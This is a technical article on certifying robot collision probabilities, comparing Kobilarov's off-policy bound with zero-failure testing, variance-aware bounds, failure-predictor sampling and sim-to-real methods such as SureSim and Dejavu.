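In the environments with scattered obstacles, the planner minimised the cost bound plus twice the violation bound. If the costs had ranged up to 10, using the same α for both bounds would have made the violation margin 10.3 points, three times the necessary 3.4, and an average bound below 5% would have been impossible. With costs between 0 and 1, both bounds have the same best α, so sharing it loosens neither.

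Changing the units of cost does not affect the bound on expected cost. Dividing every cost by 10 also divides the margin by 10, and converting back restores the original margin. Subtracting a constant does narrow the margin. If a task's cost is always between 100 and 110, the margin is proportional to 110, but subtracting 100 from every cost makes it proportional to 10. Adding 100 to the new bound gives a bound on the original expected cost, with a margin one eleventh as wide. The engineer has to know the limits of 100 and 110 from the task, because the lowest and highest costs in a sample do not establish them.

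### Few parameters and small policy steps

A bound can be close to the estimate only if the new policy is similar to the earlier ones, which is harder with many parameters. For the 24-inch aircraft, a bound of 10% from a single batch requires e^D2 to be at most 1.7, even if no run collides. The aircraft's plans have 48 parameters, so if the spreads stay the same and all parameters move equally, each can move by only about 0.11 standard deviations in the final round. If a policy had only three gains, each could move by 0.42 standard deviations under the same limit.

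PAC-NMPC minimises the bound, which keeps its steps small. Kobilarov's reward-weighted regression does not limit its steps this way, so his bounds come close to the measured collision rates only if the steps shrink on their own.

The published bound for the point robot, which is below 10%, suggests that Kobilarov's policies changed slowly between iterations. In the earlier example with three gains, whose spreads shrink by 10% per iteration, ten batches give a margin of 10.4 points. If Kobilarov used 95% confidence and all ten batches, his policies were changing more slowly than that. Under the same assumptions, the bound also limits how fast the mean could have drifted. With constant spreads and ten batches, the margin is 6.8 points for a steady drift of 0.1 standard deviations per iteration, 9.7 points for 0.15, and 18.4 points for 0.2.

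The bound therefore comes closest to the measured collision rate late in a search, when the new policy hardly differs from earlier ones. By then the robot has run nearly the same policy many times, so a plain count of recent collisions would give a similar estimate.

At the start of the search, the engineer knows much less about the new policy. If the first update reduces the point robot's estimated collision probability from 30% to 20%, one batch of 200 runs gives an upper bound of at least 37% for the new policy. The engineer cannot tell from this bound whether the update made the robot safer or more dangerous.

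## Why rare collisions are hard to certify

Late in a search, an engineer may want to know whether the collision probability is below 1% or even 0.1%. Kobilarov's bound can show this only if its margin is smaller than that limit. At 95% confidence, a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 60,000 runs, even if the new policy is identical to the earlier ones and no run collides. A margin of 0.1 percentage points takes about 6 million runs, or more than 11 years of driving at one minute per run.

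### Counting fresh runs without a collision

Fresh runs of the new policy are far cheaper for this purpose. If a policy collides with probability ε, it completes N independent runs without a collision with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to δ gives

N = log(δ) / log(1 − ε) ≈ log(1/δ)/ε.

At 95% confidence, 299 collision-free runs are enough to certify a collision probability of at most 1%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%. Kobilarov's formula requires 2·log(1/δ)/ε² runs, where ε is the limit on collision probability and δ is 0.05. That is about 2/ε times as many runs, or 200 times as many for the 1% limit and 2,000 times as many for the 0.1% limit.

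*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses this rule to certify a robot's starting policy. It also covers tests with k collisions, where the upper limit is the ε at which the probability of k or fewer collisions in N runs is δ. Certifying a collision probability of at most 1% takes 473 runs with one collision and 628 with two, compared with 299 with none. The engineer has to fix N beforehand, because extending a test from 299 to 473 runs after seeing a collision gives the policy a second chance to pass.

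The test also rejects many good policies. A policy that collides in 0.5% of runs meets the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a collision. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

### Where the bound loses so much

Kobilarov's proof bounds the mean square of the cost C times the likelihood ratio w by its worst case, as if every run ended in a collision. If C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, C² equals C, so the mean square is the average of C·w² over the old policy's runs, which equals the average of C·w over the new policy's runs. If w never exceeds W, this is at most W times the new policy's collision probability. If the two policies are identical and the collision probability is 1%, the true mean square is 0.01, but the bound uses 1.

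Keeping the smaller value gives a bound that tightens as collisions become rare. For a fixed α and n runs, the proof then yields

J(ν) ≤ Ĵ(α) + (α/2)·W·J(ν) + log(1/δ)/(αn).

The unknown J(ν) appears on both sides. If αW is below 2, solving for it gives

J(ν) ≤ [Ĵ(α) + log(1/δ)/(αn)] / (1 − αW/2).

If none of the old runs collided, Ĵ(α) is zero and the best choice is α = 1/W, so the bound becomes 2W·log(1/δ)/n. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. With identical policies, 600 runs are enough to certify a collision probability of at most 1%. In the example with three gains, where W is 8.75, the same guarantee takes about 5,200 runs, compared with 163,000 for Kobilarov's bound.

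The improvement is smaller when collisions are more common. With 60 collisions in 2,000 direct runs, the new bound is 4.1% if the engineer chose α = 0.27 in advance, compared with 8.5% for the original bound.

If the new distribution is as wide as the old one, W is infinite, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still limits the average of C·w over new runs to the square root of the product of the collision probability and the mean of w². If the three gains keep their spread of 0.5, certifying 1% this way takes about 30,000 collision-free runs, compared with 176,000 for Kobilarov's bound.

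### Carrying over the record of a safe policy

An even simpler argument uses only the old policy's collision probability. The new policy's collision probability is the average of C·w over old runs, so it is at most W times the old policy's. Suppose an old policy completed 2,621 runs without a collision. Then, with 95% confidence, its collision probability is below 0.114%, and if W = 8.75, the new policy's is below 1%.

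This limit holds even if the optimiser chose the new policy using the same runs, because the confidence level applies only to the old policy, and the step from old to new holds for every policy whose ratio stays below W. Kobilarov's bound is not guaranteed to hold when the new policy is chosen this way.

The factor W is unavoidable without further assumptions, because the new policy's collisions might all come from gains that it draws 8.75 times as often as the old policy did. The old runs would then contain only 1/8.75 as many collisions.

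However, the method needs an old policy that is already very safe. If the old policy collides in 5% of runs, the method's upper limit on the new policy's collision probability is at least 44%, even if every collision came from gains that the new policy avoids. A reweighted estimate can detect such an improvement.

Cloete and colleagues apply the argument to policies that draw a random action at every step. They cap the ratio at each step, so the limit on collision probability for a run of T steps is the old policy's limit times the cap raised to the power T. Over 100 steps, a cap of 1.01 multiplies the limit by 2.7, and a cap of 1.05 by 131. They recommend the method for tasks with few steps.

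### Published bounds that adapt to the variance

Most recent off-policy bounds give a lower limit on a reward. This is easier than giving an upper limit on a cost, because an extreme value missing from the sample can only make the true average higher. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* proposes such a lower limit, called PUB, based on a betting method like that of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. PUB has no parameter to tune, and its margin depends on the standard deviation of the reweighted rewards instead of their mean square. In tests of choosing among 48 policies on three datasets, PUB was the best of three selection methods or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

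Sakhi and colleagues compared logarithmic smoothing with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance. With 256 samples, the gap between the bound and the true value was 36% of the true value for logarithmic smoothing and 92% for empirical Bernstein. With 16,384 samples, the gaps were 3.5% and 14%. The correct choice earned a reward 80% of the time in this test, so the comparison covers a common outcome.

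An engineer can apply these lower limits to collisions by scoring the collision-free runs. The limits then lose much of their advantage once the policy changes, because the likelihood ratios vary even if no run collides. In the example with three gains, certifying a collision probability of at most 1% takes roughly 100,000 runs.

A version by Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoids this by subtracting a prediction from each outcome. If the prediction is always "no collision" and the ratio has a ceiling, every collision-free run contributes the same amount, whatever its ratio, and only collisions add variance. Certifying 1% then takes about 2,900 collision-free runs in the same example. If the ratio has no ceiling, the method limits how much it subtracts for extreme ratios and stays valid.

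With a ceiling W on the ratio, one can also divide each reweighted collision cost by W, bet on the resulting numbers between 0 and 1 to get a limit, and multiply that limit by W. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes this method for other data. If there are no collisions and the bets are as large as allowed, the result equals W times the limit from the old policy's record. But with maximum bets, a single collision with a ratio of W reduces the bettor's wealth to zero, so in practice the bets have to be smaller.

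The table shows how many runs each approach needs at 95% confidence if no run collides and the engineer chose the best settings in advance.

| Approach | Same policy, 1% | Same policy, 0.1% | Three gains changed, 1% | Three gains changed, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobilarov's bound | 60,000 | 6 million | 163,000 | 16 million |
| Variance-aware, scoring collision-free runs | 300 | 3,000 | about 100,000 | about 10 million |
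| Kobilarov's proof with the ceiling W | 600 | 6,000 | 5,200 | 52,000 |
| Old policy's record times W | 299 | 2,995 | 2,621 | 26,000 |
| Fresh runs of the new policy | 299 | 2,995 | 299 | 2,995 |

*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) extends the smoothing method to a loop that updates its policy repeatedly and reuses all earlier batches of data. In the paper's analysis of the original method, a variance term stays positive even if the old and new policies are identical, like the 1 in Kobilarov's bound. The adjusted method bounds the difference between the new policy's cost and the average cost of the earlier ones, so the term vanishes as the earlier policies approach a deterministic optimum. On an image-classification task with 100 updates, the adjusted method had an average reward of 0.558, compared with 0.508 for the original. To certify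 a collision rate with this kind of bound, an engineer would also need an upper bound on the earlier policies' collision rate.

### Learning where a policy is likely to fail

*Safe Start* (2026) explains why plain sampling needs so many runs to estimate the probability of a rare event. By its formula, estimating a probability of 0.1% to within half its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 80,000 runs. The usual ways to reduce this number are importance sampling and splitting. An engineer who can choose the test conditions can use importance sampling, which means testing mostly in dangerous situations and correcting for this with likelihood ratios. Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps.

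Importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, get it from the failures of earlier policies. A policy late in training rarely fails, but weaker versions from earlier in training fail often, and perhaps in similar situations. The method has four steps:

1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run, the stage of training and whether the run failed.
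2. Train a neural network to predict the failure probability f from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. Draw starting conditions from their normal distribution, but accept each with probability √f, so that dangerous ones appear more often.
4. Run the final policy from the accepted conditions, count each failure 1/√f times, and multiply the average by the mean of √f over ordinary starting conditions.

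Using the square root of f minimises the estimate's variance when f is accurate, because chance also affects how each run ends. An inaccurate f makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as f is never zero where the policy can fail.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a racing car and on a humanoid that had to stay standing. The typical humanoid policy had trained for 300,000 runs and fell about once in 110,000. Even 300,000 random test runs would have had a greater than 5% chance of including no falls.

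| Task | Random testing | With failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate failure rate to within a factor of 3, car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate failure rate to within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

The first two rows give the median over five policies, and the last two refer to 95% reliability. Finding one failure is much easier than estimating the failure rate, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure. The predictor also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, while the predictor-based test selected a policy more than three times as reliable.

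The method is weakest when the final policy fails in a way the earlier policies did not. Suppose the earlier policies hit obstacles because they turned too late, while the final policy turns in time but sometimes skids on tight bends. If the predictor gives those bends a failure probability of 0.0001, the test accepts only 1% of them. Each observed skid counts 100 times, but most tests will contain none and produce an estimate that is too low.

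Uesato and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on weaker policies usually overestimates the risk. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts more failures in unfamiliar conditions. As a further safeguard, they suggest running a random test alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

The point robot's first batch, with about 60 collisions, could be used to train such a predictor on starting states and goals. But unlike Kobilarov's bound, the method needs runs of the new policy and seeks out collisions, so it is best suited to simulation. It also gives an estimate rather than an upper limit with a stated confidence.

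*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes later work on predictive red-teaming, which predicts how well a policy will perform in a changed environment without running it there. According to the paper, the predictions rank environmental changes much as real trials do. An engineer can use such a ranking to decide what to test first, but it does not put an upper bound on the collision rate.

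### Testing on a real robot

Physical tests are usually far too small to certify a low collision rate. *Physical AI* gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, for which the two-sided 95% interval still includes failure rates as high as 16.8%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real runs.

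Several recent methods use trials more efficiently. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing two policies that saves up to 32% of trials by stopping early, and a binomial bound tightened by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores with more than two values, such as partial progress on a task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that graded scores can reduce the number of trials by about 45%, and that a difference took 18 trials to establish with a continuous score, compared with 80 success-or-failure trials.

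Graded scores, such as a robot's average distance from obstacles, are less helpful for certifying that collisions are rare. Average distance is quick to measure, but one policy can keep a larger average distance than another and still collide more often.

Simulation can replace some of the real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, which runs a policy many times in simulation and repeats a small random sample of those situations on the real robot. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials. SureSim saved 20–25% of the real trials in experiments on grasping and moving objects, but it saves none if real and simulated results are almost uncorrelated.

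For rare collisions, the number of paired trials still limits what the engineer can certify. The real robot might collide in 1% of the situations where the simulator predicts no collision. Ruling this out with 95% confidence takes 299 pairs without such a case, however many extra simulations the engineer runs.

If the simulator is trustworthy, running the new policy in it is almost always better than reweighting old runs. A supervised physical test can also be better than reweighting, because a test that requires zero collisions can stop at the first one. A policy that collides in 30% of runs would fail after three or four runs on average, and the test would cause only one collision. The supervisor has to count every intervention that prevented a crash as a collision. Slowing the controller for safety can invalidate the result, since *Physical AI* notes that a different control rate changes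 the system under test.

Old runs can still reduce testing. An engineer can use reweighted estimates from them to discard the worst candidate policies, then certify only the chosen one with fresh runs. At one minute per run, certifying that the collision probability is below 1% takes about five hours if the robot never collides, and certifying that it is below 0.1% takes about 50 hours.

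## When the robot or its surroundings differ from the samples

More runs tighten a bound, but they don't correct for samples taken under the wrong conditions. Suppose a policy collides in 2% of simulated runs and 6% of real ones. With 1,000 simulated runs, Kobilarov's margin is at least 7.7 percentage points, so the bound is about 9.7% and also holds for the real robot. With 20,000 runs, the margin can shrink to 1.7 points and the bound to 3.7%, which is below the real collision rate. A loose bound can hold on the real robot even when the simulator is wrong, so this is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

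### What the likelihood ratio leaves out

The dynamics drop out of the likelihood ratio because the same factor p(τ|ξ) appears in its numerator and denominator. If future runs follow a different distribution p′(τ|ξ), the correct weight is

[π(ξ|ν) / π(ξ|ν₀)] · [p′(τ|ξ) / p(τ|ξ)].

Nobody knows the second ratio for a physical robot, and the bound treats it as 1. The bound therefore applies to the new policy under the old conditions. In their first PAC-NMPC paper, Polevoy and colleagues write p(τ|ξ) as a product:

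p(τ|ξ) = p(x₀) · Πₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ),

where xₜ is the robot's state at step t and uₜ its control input. The first factor changes if an operator launches the robot from a different place or at a higher speed. The others change if the tyres wear, the battery weakens or the wind picks up.

Obstacles determine which paths count as collisions, and they also influence the path the robot takes. If someone moves an obstacle, checking the point robot's old paths for collisions in the new layout is not enough, because the avoidance force would have produced different paths.

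Small errors in a simulator can add up over a run. Suppose that, from every state, the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. After 100 steps, the real and simulated collision probabilities can differ by up to about 10 points.

The same problem affects bounds from fresh simulated runs of the new policy. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) assume that the simulator matches the robot's random behaviour exactly, and acknowledge that this never holds in practice. They also derive bounds that keep their confidence level if reality differs from the simulator by no more than a specified amount. The engineer still needs data from the real robot to justify that amount.

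### Variation that can go into the samples

Conditions may vary from run to run as long as their distribution is the same in the old and future runs. Kobilarov could therefore draw a random goal for each quadrotor flight. Sheckells and colleagues randomized the obstacle in their 2019 study of a one-fifth-scale car. Each run began with an obstacle 8 metres ahead of the car, up to 4 metres to either side of the track's centre line, and between 0.3 and 1 metre in radius.

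To account for uncertainty about pedestrians, Sefati and colleagues drew each simulated pedestrian's goal from a probability distribution and simulated a walk towards it. These pedestrians do not react to the car, but real ones may step back from a fast car or expect it to stop.

If the engineer drew the conditions from a known distribution, the likelihood ratio can also correct for a later change in that distribution. Suppose the old runs had obstacles spread evenly over 8 metres of track width, and the new task has them only in the middle 2 metres. Old runs with an obstacle in the middle then count four times, and the other runs don't count. This multiplies e^D2 by 4 and doubles the margin, from 7.7 to 15.5 points for 1,000 runs. The correction works only for obstacles that the old runs could have contained, which excludes an obstacle with a radius of 2 metres.

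### A car trained in simulation

Sheckells and colleagues tested whether guarantees from a simulator hold for a real vehicle. They drove the car by hand on artificial turf for about 30 minutes, taking care to cover the speeds and steering angles that the task would require. They then fitted a model of the form

rate of change of the state = f(x, u) + g(x, u)·w,

where f gives the average motion, w is random noise and g sets the size of the noise. Both f and g are neural networks with three hidden layers of 64 units. For a single state variable, the fit minimises the average of

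½·(error/g)² + log g.

The first term becomes large if g is too small, and the second becomes large if g is too large, so the network learns how uncertain the motion is in each situation. Here, it learned that the car's position is harder to predict at high speeds and sharp steering angles.

They compared this model with a simple geometric model of a car, once without noise and once with hand-tuned noise. They tuned the noise to find the settings whose policy performed best on the real car. Those settings may not match the real car's randomness, because extra noise can produce a more cautious policy that drives well even if the simulated collision probability is wrong.

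For each of the three models, they used PROPS to train a policy for 260 iterations of 50 runs, with a window of 20 batches and 95% confidence. The task was to follow a 22-by-14-metre oval at a target speed of 6.5 metres per second. Each run ended after seven seconds or at a collision. They then tested each policy in 200 episodes on the real car, using virtual obstacles so that collisions caused no damage.

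| Simulator used for training | Average distance from centre line | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, no noise | 1.8 m | 3.7 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| Simple model, hand-tuned noise | 1.4 m | 4.5 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| Learned model | 1.4 m | 4.7 m/s | 6.5 m/s |

The real car's average cost and collision rate stayed below the simulated bounds for the policy trained on the learned model, but not for the policy trained with hand-tuned noise. The policies from the learned and simple models had similar collision rates on the real car, so the learned model's main safety advantage was better prediction.

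The measured collision rates are uncertain. If 8 of 200 episodes ended in a collision, the measured rate would be 4%, but the true probability could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. The study also covers only one vehicle and one task.

Two features of the simulation could make its predictions wrong even if the model fits each step well. The first is that the noise is independent from one step to the next. A seven-second run has 350 steps of 0.02 seconds. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum over the run is typically about 19 times the size of one error. If a patch of slippery ground pushed the car the same way at every step, the errors would add up to 350 times the size of one.

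Second, the car kept moving between episodes, so each run started in the state where the last one ended. The distribution of start states therefore depends on the policy, and the likelihood ratio of the gains in one run does not correct for this. The start state matters here because a car travelling at 4.7 metres per second covers the 8 metres to the next obstacle in 1.7 seconds.

### A collision bound lower than the formula allows

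Sheckells and colleagues plot their collision bounds on an axis that ends at 7%. But with 20 batches of 50 runs and 95% confidence, Kobilarov's margin is at least 7.7 percentage points, even if no run collides and all 20 policies are identical. Sheckells and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One possible explanation is the ceiling b. The later PAC-NMPC papers only require b to be at least as large as the observed costs in each batch. A batch without collisions could then have b = 0 and add nothing to the divergence term. If a policy collides in 1% of runs, about 61% of batches of 50 runs contain no collision. Setting b = 0 for those batches would lower the margin to about 4.9 points and the bound to 5.9%, but Kobilarov's proof would not cover this bound.

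The difference affects the comparison between the simulators. With the full margin, every collision bound would be above 7.7%, which is higher than any collision rate that fits on the plot, so the hand-tuned model's bound would also have held. The reported failure of that bound shows that the simulated prediction was too low for the real car, but not that Kobilarov's formula would have given a wrong bound.

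The costs may be better evidence. Under the study's cost formula, driving straight into an obstacle adds about 47 to the cost of a run at any speed. A valid b is therefore at least 47, so the cost margin is at least 3.6. If Sheckells and colleagues used a valid b, the real car's average cost with the hand-tuned policy exceeded the simulated estimate by more than 3.6, which is a large error on a plot that ends at 17.5.

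### Leaving uncertainty out of the simulation

Polevoy and colleagues measured the effect of a known model error by removing the random disturbances from the planner's simulated runs but keeping them in the Monte Carlo check. With feedback, the bound on the collision probability then held in 93.9% of planning intervals, compared with 99.8% when the planner also simulated the disturbances. Without feedback, it held in 64.7%.

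Feedback helps because it keeps real runs closer to the noise-free simulation. Without feedback, the estimated collision probability exceeded the planner's upper bound in more than a third of intervals. Because the planner used 5,120 runs, its bound was always at least 3.4%, so the estimated probability in those intervals was above 3.4%.

On the one-tenth-scale rally car, the planner avoided all virtual obstacles when it had both feedback and a noise model. Without the noise model, the car hit obstacles with or without feedback. With the noise model but without feedback, it hit obstacles twice. Polevoy and colleagues suspect that the noise model missed part of the car's behaviour. Two collisions do not prove that the bounds were wrong, since a 10% limit on collision probability for each 1.2-second plan would allow up to five collisions per minute.

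In 2026, Polevoy and colleagues reported a similar test for the neural network that estimates the remaining cost after each plan. They used Monte Carlo dropout to represent the network's uncertainty. When the check included this uncertainty but the planner did not, the estimated cost exceeded its bound in 65.49% of intervals, compared with none when both included it. The estimated probability of a constraint violation exceeded its bound in 1.45% of intervals, compared with 0.34% when both did.

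The cost bound degraded more because the network's output is part of the cost, while collisions depend mainly on the car's motion. The check assumed that the network's own uncertainty was correct. It shows that the planner has to include this uncertainty to get a consistent bound, but it doesn't show that the network predicts the remaining cost correctly.

Their test with a wrong wheelbase (the distance between the axles) did not violate the bound's main assumption. They trained the networks for a wheelbase of 0.5 metres, but the planner still simulated the car's motion with the correct 0.33 metres, so the simulated runs represented the right car. A wrong wheelbase in the planner's model would have been a harder test.

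The surroundings can also differ from the simulation because they contain obstacles the robot has not seen yet. For the camera-equipped aircraft, the planner counts only obstacles in the latest depth image and up to ten earlier images. A low bound therefore does not rule out a collision with a pillar hidden behind another pillar.

### Using real runs of a trusted policy

Dejavu, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), bases its guarantee on real runs and uses the simulator only to train a candidate policy. While a policy already known to be safe keeps operating in the real environment, Dejavu reweights that policy's runs to bound the candidate's expected cost. The candidate replaces the safe policy only if the bound is below a set limit. If the simulator is poor, candidates may need more real data to pass or may never pass, but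 the guarantee stays valid.

The method uses policies with random actions, so its weights are products over time steps. Dejavu caps these products to keep them manageable. If the cap ever applies, the estimated cost is too low and the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Tangri and Calliess suggest checking the average of the capped weights, which is 1 if the cap never applies and lower otherwise.

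Dejavu was tested on three tasks, with 20 training runs on each. The "real" environments were also simulated, but they differed from the training simulators, which were deliberately too optimistic. Dejavu met its safety target on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method trained directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

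The same approach would also work with Kobilarov's bound. A new policy chosen using only the simulator does not depend on the real runs, so the proof applies to it. With 2,000 real runs and the three gains changed as in the earlier example, the margin is 9.0 points. The robot would have to draw its gains at random during normal operation, because a single fixed set of gains provides no usable likelihood ratios.

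Predictions based on real runs can still be wrong if the robot or its surroundings change later. Tangri and Calliess assume that the dynamics and the distribution of start states stay fixed, and they leave changing dynamics to future work. If a car's tyres wear during data collection, a longer window includes more runs that no longer reflect how the car handles.

### The sampled policy and the mean policy

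Operators often prefer a controller with fixed parameters. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of learning with random variation and then switching it off, because random controllers typically do not meet the standards for reliability, safety and traceability in applications such as driving. However, Kobilarov's bound covers runs with parameters drawn from the policy distribution, and a controller fixed at the mean of that distribution can behave very differently.

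Suppose a robot has to pass a narrow post, and its only parameter is how far to the left or right of the post it aims. The policy distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The robot hits the post if it aims within 0.1 metres of the centre, which happens in 8% of draws. A bound of 10% on the distribution's collision probability would therefore be correct, but a robot that executes the mean would aim straight at the post and hit it every time.

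The error can also go the other way. For example, a robot driving down a corridor might hit a wall whenever it aims more than 1.5 metres from the centre. It then collides on 13% of draws, but never when it aims at the mean.

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues limit the difference between the two. If moving the parameters by a distance r changes the expected performance by at most K·r, then the average performance of the distribution differs from that of its mean by at most

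K · √d · σ,

where d is the number of parameters and σ their standard deviation. The difference disappears as σ approaches zero. The result requires performance to change gradually with the parameters. In the post example, the outcome jumps from a certain miss to a certain hit, so no finite K exists. Random disturbances can smooth out this jump.

The aircraft planner's last iteration narrows the policy distribution, which reduces the difference between the distribution's collision probability and the mean policy's. In the post example, narrowing the spread to 0.05 metres would raise the distribution's collision probability from 8% to 95%, which shows that the mean policy is dangerous. In the corridor, it would lower the probability from 13% to almost zero.

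The runs for this last bound must come from the narrowed distribution. An aircraft plan has 11 steps with four inputs each, or 44 parameters. If the planner halved the spread of every parameter and reused runs from the wider distribution, e^D2 would be about 80 million, and the bound would be useless.

The collision probabilities of the distribution and its mean can still differ slightly, and the difference may grow with the number of parameters. If K is 0.5 and the spread is 0.05, they can differ by up to 2.5 percentage points with one parameter and up to about 17 with 44. Simulating the mean plan itself removes this difference.
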